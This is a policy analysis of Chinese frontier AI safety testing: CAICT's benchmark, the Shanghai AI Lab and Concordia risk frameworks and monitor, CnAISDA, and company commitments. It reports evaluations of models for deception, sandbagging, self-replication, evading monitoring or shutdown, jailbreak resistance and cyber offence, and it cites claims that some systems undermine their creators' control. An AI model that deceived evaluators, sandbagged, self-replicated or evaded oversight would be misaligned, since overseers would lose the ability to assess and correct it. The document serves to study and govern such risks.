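The coding evaluation is part of the AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests that CAICT and more than 30 other organisations launched through the industry alliance. The first version, in April 2024, covered content, data security and ethics. It also included items that ChinAI translates as "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity". Like the questions in the filing test, these items test only what a model writes, so they don't show what it would do.

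In the 8 May 2025 update, CAICT reported only on hallucination, in which a model presents invented information as fact. All 15 language models tested did so more than 10% of the time. CAICT's January report gives a rate above 30% for models that also handle images or sound. Hallucination is a serious problem in places such as hospitals, but it has little to do with weapons or loss of control.

ChinAI first concluded that the benchmark was shrinking, then issued a correction after finding the coding tests. AI Safety in China still calls the results published in 2025 narrower than the original plan, because they covered only hallucination and coding.

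CAICT widened the benchmark on 10 February 2026 with version 2.0. A new section on frontier safety covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Other new sections cover AI agents and particular industries, such as energy and finance. CAICT had included loss of control in its testing plan less than three months after giving it a medium-low priority, as its call for long-term monitoring had implied. Tests for help with CBRN weapons would also fit under misuse in dangerous fields.

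The first results of 2026 were for agents that run on a user's own device. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. Evidently, years of work on content safety do not make an agent's actions safe. A phone assistant, for example, might decline to write an insult but follow an instruction to send someone's private files to a stranger.

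In March 2026 CAICT invited companies to register for another round of tests. It planned to run them in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. The programme included coding models, AI smartphones, platforms for developing large models, and agents that automate security work. AI Safety in China noted that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and that CAICT had not said clearly when it would systematically test the new frontier risks.

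Companies also have little legal pressure to ask for those tests. ChinAI cites an interview with Zhang Linghan, a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, on how China regulates frontier AI. The rules do not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting to the government in time. A developer can therefore seek a certificate for its coding model or smartphone without testing for deception.

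## Frontier risk testing at Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI

Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, was already testing models for deception in the summer of 2025, when CAICT's published results covered only hallucination and coding. That July, the lab and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a procedure for finding, measuring and responding to the most serious risks of general-purpose models. The lab also released results for 18 models, which it had tested for hacking, biological knowledge and self-replication, among other things, but not for the political content that dominates the CAC's filing test.

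Western developers and safety institutes would find most of this familiar. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the American evaluation group METR, describes company policies that set conditions for halting development and call for tests of a model's full capabilities. The Shanghai framework also ties test results to decisions about release. The lab ran its agent tests with Inspect, a program from the British government's AI safety institute.

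But a company's policy governs its own models, and none of the 18 models came from Shanghai AI Lab. Eight were from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the other ten from Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The lab could judge that a model needed tighter controls, but it could not make the developer add them.

### Lines and zones

AI45Lab's web page on the project, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, defines the framework's four risk domains by the source of the threat. Misuse risks come from malicious people. Accident risks come from an operator's mistake or a model's misjudgement in critical infrastructure, and systemic risks come from a mismatch between AI and social institutions. Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It can be passive, when people gradually give up oversight, or active, when a system undermines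 its overseers.

The Shanghai definition of loss of control is much narrower than TC260's use of 失控 ("loss of control"), which also covers a faulty robot in a warehouse. Under the Shanghai definitions, the robot's malfunction would count as an accident because its owners can still switch it off.

The framework then sets red lines, which are outcomes that nobody should accept, and yellow lines, which are concrete threat scenarios that could lead to those outcomes and so serve as early warnings. In an invented example from biology, the red line might be an epidemic that a terrorist started with a model's help, and the yellow line might be a model that can tell a novice why a laboratory procedure failed. The framework places each model in one of three zones according to its position relative to these lines.

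| Zone | Meaning | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is manageable | Routine release, with continuous monitoring |
| Yellow | The model has crossed an early-warning line | Stronger safeguards and controlled release, for example with identity checks on users |
| Red | The risk is intolerable | The developer suspends development, release or both until it has reduced the risk |

Assessors rate a model by examining its deployment environment (where it runs), the threat source (who or what could cause the harm) and the enabling capability (what the model can do). TC260's grading scheme has no separate factor for a malicious user, so it may rate an unreleased model with expert knowledge of pathogens too low. A Shanghai assessor would have to consider the possibility that a single employee might want to start an epidemic, and could rate the model yellow or red on that basis.

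### One model in the hacking test

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the evaluation. Its cyber test results for DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of the reasoning model R1, show how a model is assigned to a risk zone.

1. For the environment, the lab gives the model a computer with hacking tools, internet access and permission to install more software.
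2. The assumed threat source is a moderately skilled criminal who wants to attack known weaknesses faster.
3. To measure capability, the lab sets 40 professional tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which contestants break into a system to find a hidden string of text. The model runs commands, reads the results and tries again. It gets one run at each task, with up to 30 messages and three answers.
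4. R1 solves ten of the 40 tasks, or 25%, the highest score of any model. OpenAI's o4-mini and two Claude models solve nine.
5. The lab also simulates whole attacks, from scanning a network to evading its defences. It concludes that no model crosses the yellow line for cyber offence, so R1 is green in this area.

The detailed results support that verdict for mid-2025. Nearly all the tasks that the models solved had taken the fastest human team under 11 minutes. The models also rarely recovered from a mistake. Of their 90 solutions, 83 came with the first answer.

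But extra reasoning made a large difference. Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b solved 5% of the tasks with its reasoning mode off and 17.5% with it on. A developer or user can therefore greatly change a model's hacking ability without training a new model, and an assessor who tests only the weaker mode will underestimate that ability.

The test's limit of 30 messages probably held the scores down, since an attacker could let an agent work for days. Internet access may have pushed them up, because contestants often publish solutions after a competition. Within months the best score on the same tasks had risen to 40%, according to Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

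### Results in seven areas

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, version 1.5, dated 15 February 2026, updated five of its seven risk areas. The lab found no model in the red zone, but several areas looked worse than hacking.

| Area | Result in July 2025 | In the 2026 update? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes, with more complex scenarios |
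| Biology and chemistry | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow | Yes, including models that persuade other models |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | No model crossed the yellow line | Yes, with agents that expand their own memory and tools |
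| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow | Yes |
| Collusion between agents | No zone | No |

In the self-replication test, the agent has to install a complete working copy of itself, including its trained parameters, on another machine without human supervision. A question bank can't measure this ability. In the deception tests, the lab checks whether models lie under pressure or sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly in an evaluation.

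The heading "uncontrolled AI research and development" is misleading. In 2025 the lab defined this risk as a model that appears to share its developers' objective while secretly pursuing another, which is different from AI that keeps improving itself without human engineers. The lack of a yellow result in this area is therefore not evidence that such self-improvement is far away.

The yellow line for persuasion, by contrast, is probably too low, or else it needs to distinguish a model that can change someone's opinion from one that can manipulate a population. If most chatbots on the market are already past the line, the framework calls for restricting most chatbots. Few developers will do so, and a warning that nearly every product sets off is easy to ignore in areas where it matters more.

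The largest gap is in biology. In 2025 the lab said it needed detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment before it could say more about biological and chemical risks. The 2026 version covers newer models and adds measures to reduce risks in other areas, but biological and chemical risks are not among the five subjects it updates. The lab's most detailed follow-up is therefore on deception and autonomy, and it has not settled whether most models had crossed the early-warning threshold for weapons.

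Other Chinese groups also now test for frontier risks. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026) presents a separate set of tests from researchers around the ethicist Zeng Yi. Its title page lists 21 authors and five institutions, but Zeng belongs to all five, so counting institutions would overstate the size of the field.

### Models that anyone can download

The framework's yellow zone assumes that the developer controls access to the model, but anyone can download R1 and run it without an identity check. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai published a companion document for open-weight models like R1, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026). It builds on version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework, which the lab and Concordia had issued in July.

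For a yellow model, a developer should now hold back full release of the weights. It can let vetted researchers use the model, open access in stages, or offer the model through its own servers while it considers whether to publish the weights. Z.ai used such a staged approach for GLM-5.3. A red model stays unreleased. If a developer discovers after release that a model belongs in the red zone, it can't take the model back, so hosting platforms and defenders have to limit the damage.

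Open models also need different tests from closed ones. An assessor can test a closed model as customers will use it, with its safeguards in place. For an open model, Tse and colleagues want the assessor to act like a capable attacker by retraining the model on harmful material, editing its parameters and seeing what it can then do. A model that refuses every question about nerve agents may be green when it runs on a company's servers but yellow when users can download it, because an attacker can often undo the refusals with a few steps of extra training. The most durable defence Tse and colleagues identify is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, although a user can still supply that material later.

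They also weigh a fourth factor, society's resilience. A model crosses the threshold when the other three factors together exceed what society can absorb. For example, a country where DNA suppliers screen their orders could tolerate more biological knowledge in a model than one where they don't. This is sensible for a product sold in one country, but people in every country can download an open model. The limit for an open model should arguably depend on what the least prepared country can absorb, because an epidemic that began there would spread to others.

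Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of the companion's list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, and they promise to add it if that changes. This is hard to reconcile with their warning in the same document about flaws in open models, such as an ability to game monitoring after release. They say such a flaw spreads to all the applications built on the model, and that nobody can force users to install a fix. The same would be true of a tendency to evade shutdown.

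### Safety in step with capability

Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, argues that AI safety should advance in step with capability. The lab calls this the "AI-45° Law" and presents its evaluations as an application of it. The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, where the line rises at 45 degrees if both improve at the same rate.

Zhou accepts continued progress, which makes the idea easy to combine with a government policy that puts innovation first. But it rules out the common plan of building a powerful system now and making it safe later. Safety research takes time, so if it falls behind during a year of fast progress, it may still be behind when the next model arrives. The red zone gives the principle some force because a developer whose model falls in it has to stop until safety catches up.

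The difficulty is measurement. Capability and safety have no common unit, so the angle of the line depends on how the assessor draws the axes. In the 2025 report, the lab calculates a model's capability on each benchmark relative to the other models tested:

(model's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Scores on one mathematics contest ranged from 6.7 to 86.7, so a model that scored 56.7 appeared on the graph at 0.625. If the lab had included a model that scored 100, the same model with the same score would have appeared at about 0.54.

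The hacking test defines a model's safety score as 1 minus the share of tasks it solves. R1 scores 0.75, and a small Llama model that solves nothing scores the maximum of 1. The lab found that more capable models were less safe by this measure and described "an inherent trade-off". The finding is close to circular, because the safety score is itself an inverted measure of capability. A skilled model that refused every criminal request would still look dangerous if it solved the competition tasks. No developer could follow Zhou's law by this measure, because every improvement in hacking skill counts as a loss of safety.

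To check the law, an evaluator has to measure a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards separately.

### Concordia's risk monitor

Concordia AI scores capability and safety separately in its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it launched with a report for the third quarter of 2025. The platform tracks models from 15 developers in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. In each area, a model receives a capability score and a safety score from public benchmarks, and a Risk Index that reflects both. If two models have the same capability score in biology, the one that answers more harmful questions should have the higher index.

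The GPT and Claude families include some of the most capable models, yet their risk indices stayed low in all four areas, which shows that the index measures more than ability. They were also the only families that consistently scored above 80 on a test of 31 jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards.

For the industry as a whole, the 2025 report gives little sign of safety keeping pace.

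| Area | Rise in the highest index over a year | Findings behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | 31% | Best score for exploiting software flaws rose from 55.4 to 91.7 |
| Biology | 38% | Four models beat human experts at correcting laboratory protocols; on one test only 15% of models refused more than 80% of harmful questions |
| Chemistry | 17% | Knowledge rose slightly; refusals hardly improved |
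| Loss of control | 50% | 30% of models scored below 50 on a test of honesty |

*10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises these figures as a sharp rise in frontier risk. But each figure tracks the highest index that any model has reached so far, so it cannot fall even if every later model is safer. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax peaked early and then declined in three of the four areas. The highest index is still useful for assessing misuse, since an attacker can choose the least protected model, but it doesn't describe the typical model.

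Comparing reasoning models with other models gives better evidence about Zhou's law. The reasoning models scored far higher on capability but about the same on safety.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, released on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. One likely reason is that developers can work on misuse by collecting dangerous requests, training a model to refuse them and counting the refusals. They have no comparable list of cases for training a model to accept shutdown, or to behave the same way whether or not anyone is watching.

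The evidence for the second half of that finding is also less direct. Concordia treats honesty as an early warning for loss of control, since a dishonest model might misreport its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable, but a model can lie in a conversation without being able to copy itself to a server, and an honest model could still ignore an order to stop. Stagnant honesty scores show that developers have not solved a problem related to loss of control, but they do not measure how close any model is to escaping.

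Concordia launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July 2026, at WAIC. In an update on 12 August, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. The rise is far larger than the increases of 17% to 50% in the first report. Some of it may come from the new version, because changing the benchmarks or scale can move an index even when the models stay the same. But capability has also grown quickly, as the American government's tests of GLM-5.2 showed. Crossing the threshold has no legal effect in China, so a company can keep selling a model that does.

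### Concordia as participant and chronicler

Concordia AI is also the main English-language source on Chinese AI safety. It publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China* and an annual report, *The State of AI Safety in China*. The report's 2026 edition came out on 14 July with a companion website. English accounts of CAICT's risk ranking and TC260's working group depend heavily on the newsletter.

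Concordia AI takes part in much of what it reports on. It co-wrote both frameworks and rates the developers. It hosted its own safety forum at WAIC in 2024, 2025 and 2026. Concordia AI describes the 2024 forum, and its *Special Edition* describes the 2025 one. Its head, Brian Tse, sits on the steering committee of Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues' *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international statement of research priorities, with Xue Lan and the computer scientist Andrew Yao.

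GLM-5.3 shows how the roles overlap. The newsletter covered the model's staged release on 10 September. Two months later, the open-weight framework cited the release as an example of good practice. Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which made the model. The release may well have been careful, but a reader who found it praised in both places would be relying on connected sources.

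Anyone who reads Chinese can check Concordia's reports of what a Chinese standard says, and there is little reason to doubt them. Its judgements about what is important deserve more caution. Because Concordia exists to reduce catastrophic risk, it will naturally notice a paragraph on self-replication in a long policy document, and a reader of its newsletter could come to think that Chinese officials spend more time on the subject than they do.

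The bias does not seem to be national, since Concordia has published findings that do not flatter its Chinese partners. Its first monitoring report gave the best results to two American model families and singled out Tencent's Hunyuan for a steep rise in biological risk. The newsletter has also pointed out omissions, such as the absence of CBRN weapons from CAICT's 2025 report.

The size of China's technical safety field is harder to judge from outside, because Concordia AI assembled the main dataset of Chinese papers and decided which ones were relevant to frontier safety. A strict definition would exclude most work on toxicity and bias, while a loose one could include almost any paper on reliable models. The dataset is more useful for seeing what researchers work on. It shows strong work on robustness, including jailbreaks of multi-agent systems. Alignment research has spread beyond standard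 training on human ratings, and evaluators pay more attention to power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse. Work on interpreting the internals of frontier models appears more limited. This is a particular weakness for addressing loss of control, since inspectors who can't see inside a model have to rely on its behavior in tests.

### Has the lab shaped official texts?

The strongest evidence that the lab has influenced the official framework is the roles its people hold. Zhou Bowen chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, and his colleague Wang Yingchun explained version 2.0 of the framework on the CAC's website, as China Daily reported. Version 2.0 came out two months after the lab's own framework. Its acknowledgements include leading research labs, the Carnegie Endowment notes.

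The lab's testing also resembles a later entry in TC260's official list of risks. In July 2025 the lab was testing whether models deliberately did badly in evaluations, and in September 2026 TC260 added models that hide their abilities from evaluators to the list. The lab's experts were well placed to suggest the entry.

But TC260 did not need to learn about frontier risk from the lab. It had warned about self-replication and biological weapons in February 2024, well over a year before the lab and Concordia published anything on red and yellow lines. For deceptive models, its drafters referred to industry reports, and foreign companies had by then published several. A commentary on a finished text also does not show that the commentator helped to write it. Lin (2025), in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, credits research organisations and leading companies with helping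 the government draft version 2.0, so the lab was at most one of many contributors.

The official texts also lack the most distinctive parts of the lab's method. TC260 does not require a developer to suspend work when a model fails a test for a dangerous ability. If the lab had decisively shaped the framework, it would probably include some version of the yellow line. Zhou's publication page at Tsinghua University lists the 2025 evaluation (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) and says that international AI safety institutions have adopted it. The page does not name these institutions or claim that the evaluation influenced a Chinese standard.

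Some of the influence runs the other way, as when Tse and colleagues cite TC260's framework to support clearer rules on prohibited uses of open models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* accurately describes the lab's work as a risk strategy from a key state-backed institution, but that backing does not make it state policy. The lab has probably helped officials describe deceptive and uncontrollable models more precisely, but it has not yet persuaded them to specify the point at which a developer must stop.

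## The China AI Safety and Development Association and company commitments

Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT both belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of eight institutions that represents China in international discussions of frontier risk. Scientists and former officials who had warned about these risks for years launched the association in Paris in February 2025. Chinese AI companies renewed a set of voluntary safety commitments at a session it organised that July.

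### From private worries to Bletchley

A few leading Chinese experts were worried about advanced AI as early as 2016, according to *new report on the state of ai safety in china*, a forum post, but they were exceptions. More academics took up the subject after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Even then, China's two main AI conferences held no dedicated discussions of it.

In May 2023, Chinese academics and industry leaders, including the ethicist Zeng Yi, signed a one-sentence statement from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That October, prominent Chinese AI scientists joined Western colleagues in Oxford and signed a letter calling for coordinated global action against "uncontrolled frontier AI development". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) argue in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers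 Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that such statements helped make AI safety a respectable subject for Chinese policy, though still secondary to economic growth.

The Oxford meeting was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together mainly Chinese and Western experts. One of the main conveners is Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* adds that the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, is closely involved.

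The dialogues' statements have become more urgent. Earlier ones described mostly future risks, but the "Shanghai Consensus" of July 2025 warned that some current systems show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI reports that the statement called for safety assurances from developers, red lines for AI behaviour that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Yao, Xue Lan and the former diplomat Fu Ying all signed it. The statement expresses the signatories' personal views, but they have access to ministers.

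The Chinese government joined the discussion at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. A vice-minister of science and technology led a delegation of academics, and China signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". About two weeks earlier, it had published a Global AI Governance Initiative. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, sees this as part of a pattern in which China prepares to join an international effort by first launching a domestic version in the Party's own language.

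### The empty seat

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and China had no equivalent. Chinese representatives attended the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, but China was not among the countries that agreed there to build a network of institutes. When the network first met, in San Francisco that November, its ten members did not include China, although individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) leaves open whether the organisers had kept China out or Beijing had been slow to create an institute.

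Several groups in China seem to have wanted to become the national AI safety institute. At BAAI's conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists welcomed the idea of such an institute after the American physicist Max Tegmark raised it. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" the same month, and in September he showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Separate institutes opened in Beijing, under Zeng, and in Shanghai. Singer, Elmgren and Guest point out that setting up the association as a network allowed the government to avoid choosing between the candidates. Zeng's Beijing institute is not a member of the association, but his employer, the Institute of Automation, is.

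The association launched on 11 February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), the organisers' own account from the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, reports more than 150 on-site registrations and 140,000 online viewers. Xue Lan introduced the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. Tegmark warned of existential risks from uncontrolled systems, while the director of an industry ministry laboratory spoke about AI in farming, business and medicine.

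The association also circulated a six-point initiative, which covers frontier risk more directly than most Chinese texts of the time. It calls for scientific agreement on red lines, cooperation to stop terrorists from using AI, and ways to curb the spread of dangerous models.

Singer and colleagues reprint the proposal in both Chinese and English, and the English version is somewhat stronger. In English, the association wants to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese has only 进行预警, "give early warning". A threshold would commit its supporters to naming a level of capability that triggers a response, whereas a warning could be no more than a public statement.

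### Members and leading figures

The eight members have not changed since the launch:

- **Universities and research institutes:** Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- **State-backed laboratories:** BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- **Government think tanks:** CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), both under the industry ministry

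CCID is the surprising member, because it has done little on AI policy abroad and mostly provides research and support for industry, including the semiconductor association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative help, or represent development interests in a group with many safety specialists.

Tsinghua is the centre of the network. The association's address and telephone number are at the university, and Yao, Xue and Fu all work there. In early 2025 the association's website named ten "experts" but no director.

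Yao gives the group its scientific authority. He directs Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and leads the Qi Zhi Institute, whose researchers have worked on deception by AI agents. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he compared advanced AI to a new and far more powerful species and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xi Jinping had publicly praised his scientific work in a letter only weeks before, so scientists can apparently speak bluntly about extinction without losing official favour.

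Xue connects the group to domestic policy through his advisory roles, and he runs the Tsinghua institute that co-hosted the Paris launch. He also led the drafting of a paper by several Chinese institutions that presented AI safety as a global public good. That idea suits a government that wants a larger role in setting international rules.

Fu, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's main public advocate, although the website did not list her. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. In a *South China Morning Post* article, she called the association equivalent to other countries' institutes and wrote that it had government support. She also disagreed with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio about open models, accepting that they may be easier to misuse but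 arguing that their transparency helps people find problems. Her argument also defends the open models of China's leading developers.

Members of the group have also contributed to international assessments. Zeng and the Tsinghua scientist Zhang Ya-Qin advised on the first International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chaired. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write it and returned for the 2026 edition (Rismani, McGlynn and colleagues, 2026).

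### Why "development" is in the name

The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (literally "China AI Development and Safety Research Network"), reverses the order. The English order emphasises what foreign safety institutes care about, while the Chinese order puts the government's economic priority first. However, the organisers' English account of the Paris launch uses both orders.

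The association's name would probably have included "development" even without a foreign audience. DigiChina explains that balancing development and security is one of Xi's central political messages, so a body devoted only to safety would have looked odd. The 2023 rules on generative AI also pair the two. The word helps specialists in frontier risk argue within the government that they are not trying to stop Chinese AI.

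It also leaves the association without a clear rule for when the two aims conflict. If a member laboratory found that a leading Chinese model could help a novice make a pathogen, safety would favour delaying the release, while development might favour going ahead. The six-point initiative gives the association no say in the decision.

### What the British institute has

Singer and colleagues compared the association with the British institute in June 2025.

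| | British institute | CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Form | New government body | Network of existing institutions |
| Budget | £50 million a year | No separate budget apparent |
| Staff | More than 100, full-time | No dedicated staff apparent |
| Model testing | Tests models for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks | None of its own; some members test models |
| Main purpose | Testing, research and international work | Representing China abroad and advising the government |

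The comparison understates China's total capacity because it leaves out the members' own staff. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab both run substantial testing programmes. But each chooses its own tests, and nobody at the association is responsible for combining the results or deciding which model to examine next.

It was uncertain at first whether the association had official support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who heads an innovation centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said publicly that the institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI identifies this as the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement fell well short of giving the association a mandate, and he did not announce any powers or money for it.

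### Activity in 2026

The association was less visible at the next global summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. China sent a smaller delegation than to Paris and mostly repeated earlier positions, according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, which notes that the Chinese New Year holiday may be part of the reason. Liang Zheng did sit on one of the summit's working groups and comment on its final documents, but Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance describes him as its vice-dean, not as the association's representative.

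The association's clearest activity of the year was a closed-door meeting in Shanghai on 18 July on frontier AI and critical infrastructure. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, reports more than 70 participants, including members of delegations from Britain, the United States, India and Singapore and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao named three main risks of frontier AI: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion". He also described his team's work on automated evaluation and argued that countries can build trust through open methods and reproducible tests.

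Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab presented a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". Such models usually grade how well an organisation manages a problem, so this one may be more useful for inspecting a developer than for testing a chatbot. It could also find its way into official standards, as TC260 had listed "AI security capability maturity assessment" among its 2026 priorities in April, according to AI Safety in China. The association's website lists Zhou Bowen and Wei Kai, who help lead TC260's AI safety group, among its leaders.

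The experts have most plausibly gained influence by taking up an idea in international meetings, developing it at their own institutions and then arguing for it on Chinese committees. Zhou's calls follow this path. At the group's first meeting in March, he proposed that countries explore recognising one another's test results, and participants at the July dialogue discussed mutual recognition of standards. The association provides the international meetings, but TC260 and the ministries make the decisions.

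### What the companies promised

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments, which the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance had organised with CAICT. They included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance, along with the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* summarises their six promises:

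1. Set up and fund teams that work on safety.
2. Test models rigorously, including by red-teaming.
3. Strengthen data security.
4. Protect the software and hardware that AI runs on.
5. Be more transparent and allow outside oversight.
6. Advance research on frontier safety, particularly for agents and embodied AI.

The second promise is the most relevant to dangerous capabilities. Signatories will "conduct safety assessments before models and services are made public", in the translation by Zhang and colleagues, and continue testing throughout the model's life. The CAC's filing process already required the companies to assess public chatbots, mostly for content. The promised red-teaming and alignment checks go beyond that requirement, although the text does not specify which dangers they must cover.

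In July 2025 the companies' promises became the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. The first five stayed the same. The sixth now covers preventing risks in "frontier fields" and assessing the abuse of AI in high-risk situations. This could include weapons, but the framework does not define frontier risks. The new version also drops the references to agents and embodied AI. A new seventh promise commits signatories to take part in international discussions and share good practice.

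The number of signatories is uncertain. Concordia AI found 22 names on the official website, the original 17 plus Honor, Vivo, ZTE, Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. Yet AI Frontiers described DeepSeek as "conspicuously absent" from the second round. The website may have carried over the original signatories without showing that each had accepted the new text. The five new companies are phone makers, a telecoms equipment company and cybersecurity firms, so they add little coverage of frontier developers, and DeepSeek's absence matters more than all five additions if it did stay out.

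### The missing red lines

At the Seoul summit, AI companies from several countries had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the obvious model for the Chinese text. The organisers had approached Chinese companies beforehand, but only Zhipu signed at the time. MiniMax and 01.AI signed around the time of the Paris summit in February 2025. Most signatories of the Chinese text, including Alibaba and Tencent, have therefore made only the domestic commitments.

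| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks across a model's life | Test before release and throughout a model's life |
| Thresholds | Define the level of risk that would be intolerable | None |
| Stopping | Do not develop or deploy a model if its risks cannot stay below the thresholds | None |
| Publication | Publish a safety framework | Increase transparency |
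| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | More comprehensive security promises |
| Open-source models | No specific provision | Take appropriate safety measures |

Singer emphasises the similarities, including some identical wording, and considers them good evidence that Seoul inspired the Chinese text. He suggests that its drafters left out red lines because the government was promoting AI for economic growth and did not want to appear to over-regulate.

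The omission is serious because a company whose model has dangerous biological knowledge can test the model, record the result and release it anyway without breaking any of its Chinese commitments. Under the Seoul text, it would have to compare the result with a limit it had already set, and withhold the model if it could not reduce the risk. The Chinese provision on open-source models is useful because Chinese developers release so many of them, but it is hard for outsiders to check whether a company's measures are "appropriate".

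CAICT tried to introduce more of this approach. It asked signatories to submit details of their safety teams and evaluation data by 15 March 2025, and pointed them to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, which link safeguards to dangerous capabilities.

### Have the companies kept their word?

Concordia AI has found that three of 13 Chinese developers (23%) had published results of risk evaluations. This figure measures disclosure more than overall compliance. A company that tested its models carefully but published nothing would keep its promise on testing but do little to meet the one on transparency.

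The record on the Seoul commitments is worse. By late 2025, none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers. Foreign companies have also fallen short. IAPS reported in early 2026 that several signatories had still not published the safety frameworks they had promised.

CAICT's collection of good practices provides little information about individual companies. The commitments website has short summaries of 43 practices, about seven for each of the original six promises, but Concordia AI found them generic. CAICT's test results do not provide much company-level information either, because they are mostly anonymised.

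Later evidence suggests that companies have done more safety work without becoming much more open about it. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber abilities but has not disclosed the evaluations. In October 2026, 22 months after ByteDance promised to fund safety teams, Concordia AI reported that the company had a new safety department.

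Zhipu, now Z.ai, has publicly done the most, by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages and writing an open-weight framework with Concordia AI. The framework's rule against releasing red-zone models is close to the commitment Zhipu made in Seoul. But the framework addresses developers in general, so Z.ai would fulfil that commitment more clearly by publishing thresholds for its own models and the results of testing against them.

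The count remains three in 13 because a department, a staged release and an undisclosed test are not published results. But these developments suggest that the count understates how much safety work Chinese companies do.

The commitments could still become binding. Singer points out that working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020 that later formed the basis for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The alliance also remains close to the government. SESEC's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* lists a deputy director-general from the industry ministry among the attendees in February, and a former vice-minister chairs the alliance's strategic committee. But no pledge on frontier risk has become a rule in this way, and the earlier rules covered technologies that affected public opinion,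 which regulators already wanted to control.

### Institute in waiting or diplomatic voice?

Some observers treat CnAISDA as the beginning of a national safety institute. Its members already know how to test advanced models, a senior planning official has confirmed government support, and two of its leading figures help run the group that drafts AI safety standards. Britain's safety institute grew out of an earlier body, the Frontier AI Taskforce. If a serious incident convinced Chinese leaders that they needed a national testing body, they could give this network money and legal powers faster than they could assemble a new one.

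The other view is that the association exists mainly for foreign audiences. Its website had no Chinese version in 2025, and it describes its work mainly as representing China in talks with other institutes. Singer and colleagues think the government backs the association mostly because it wants to take part in global governance. The association appeared less than three months after the San Francisco meeting that China could not formally join, which supports their view.

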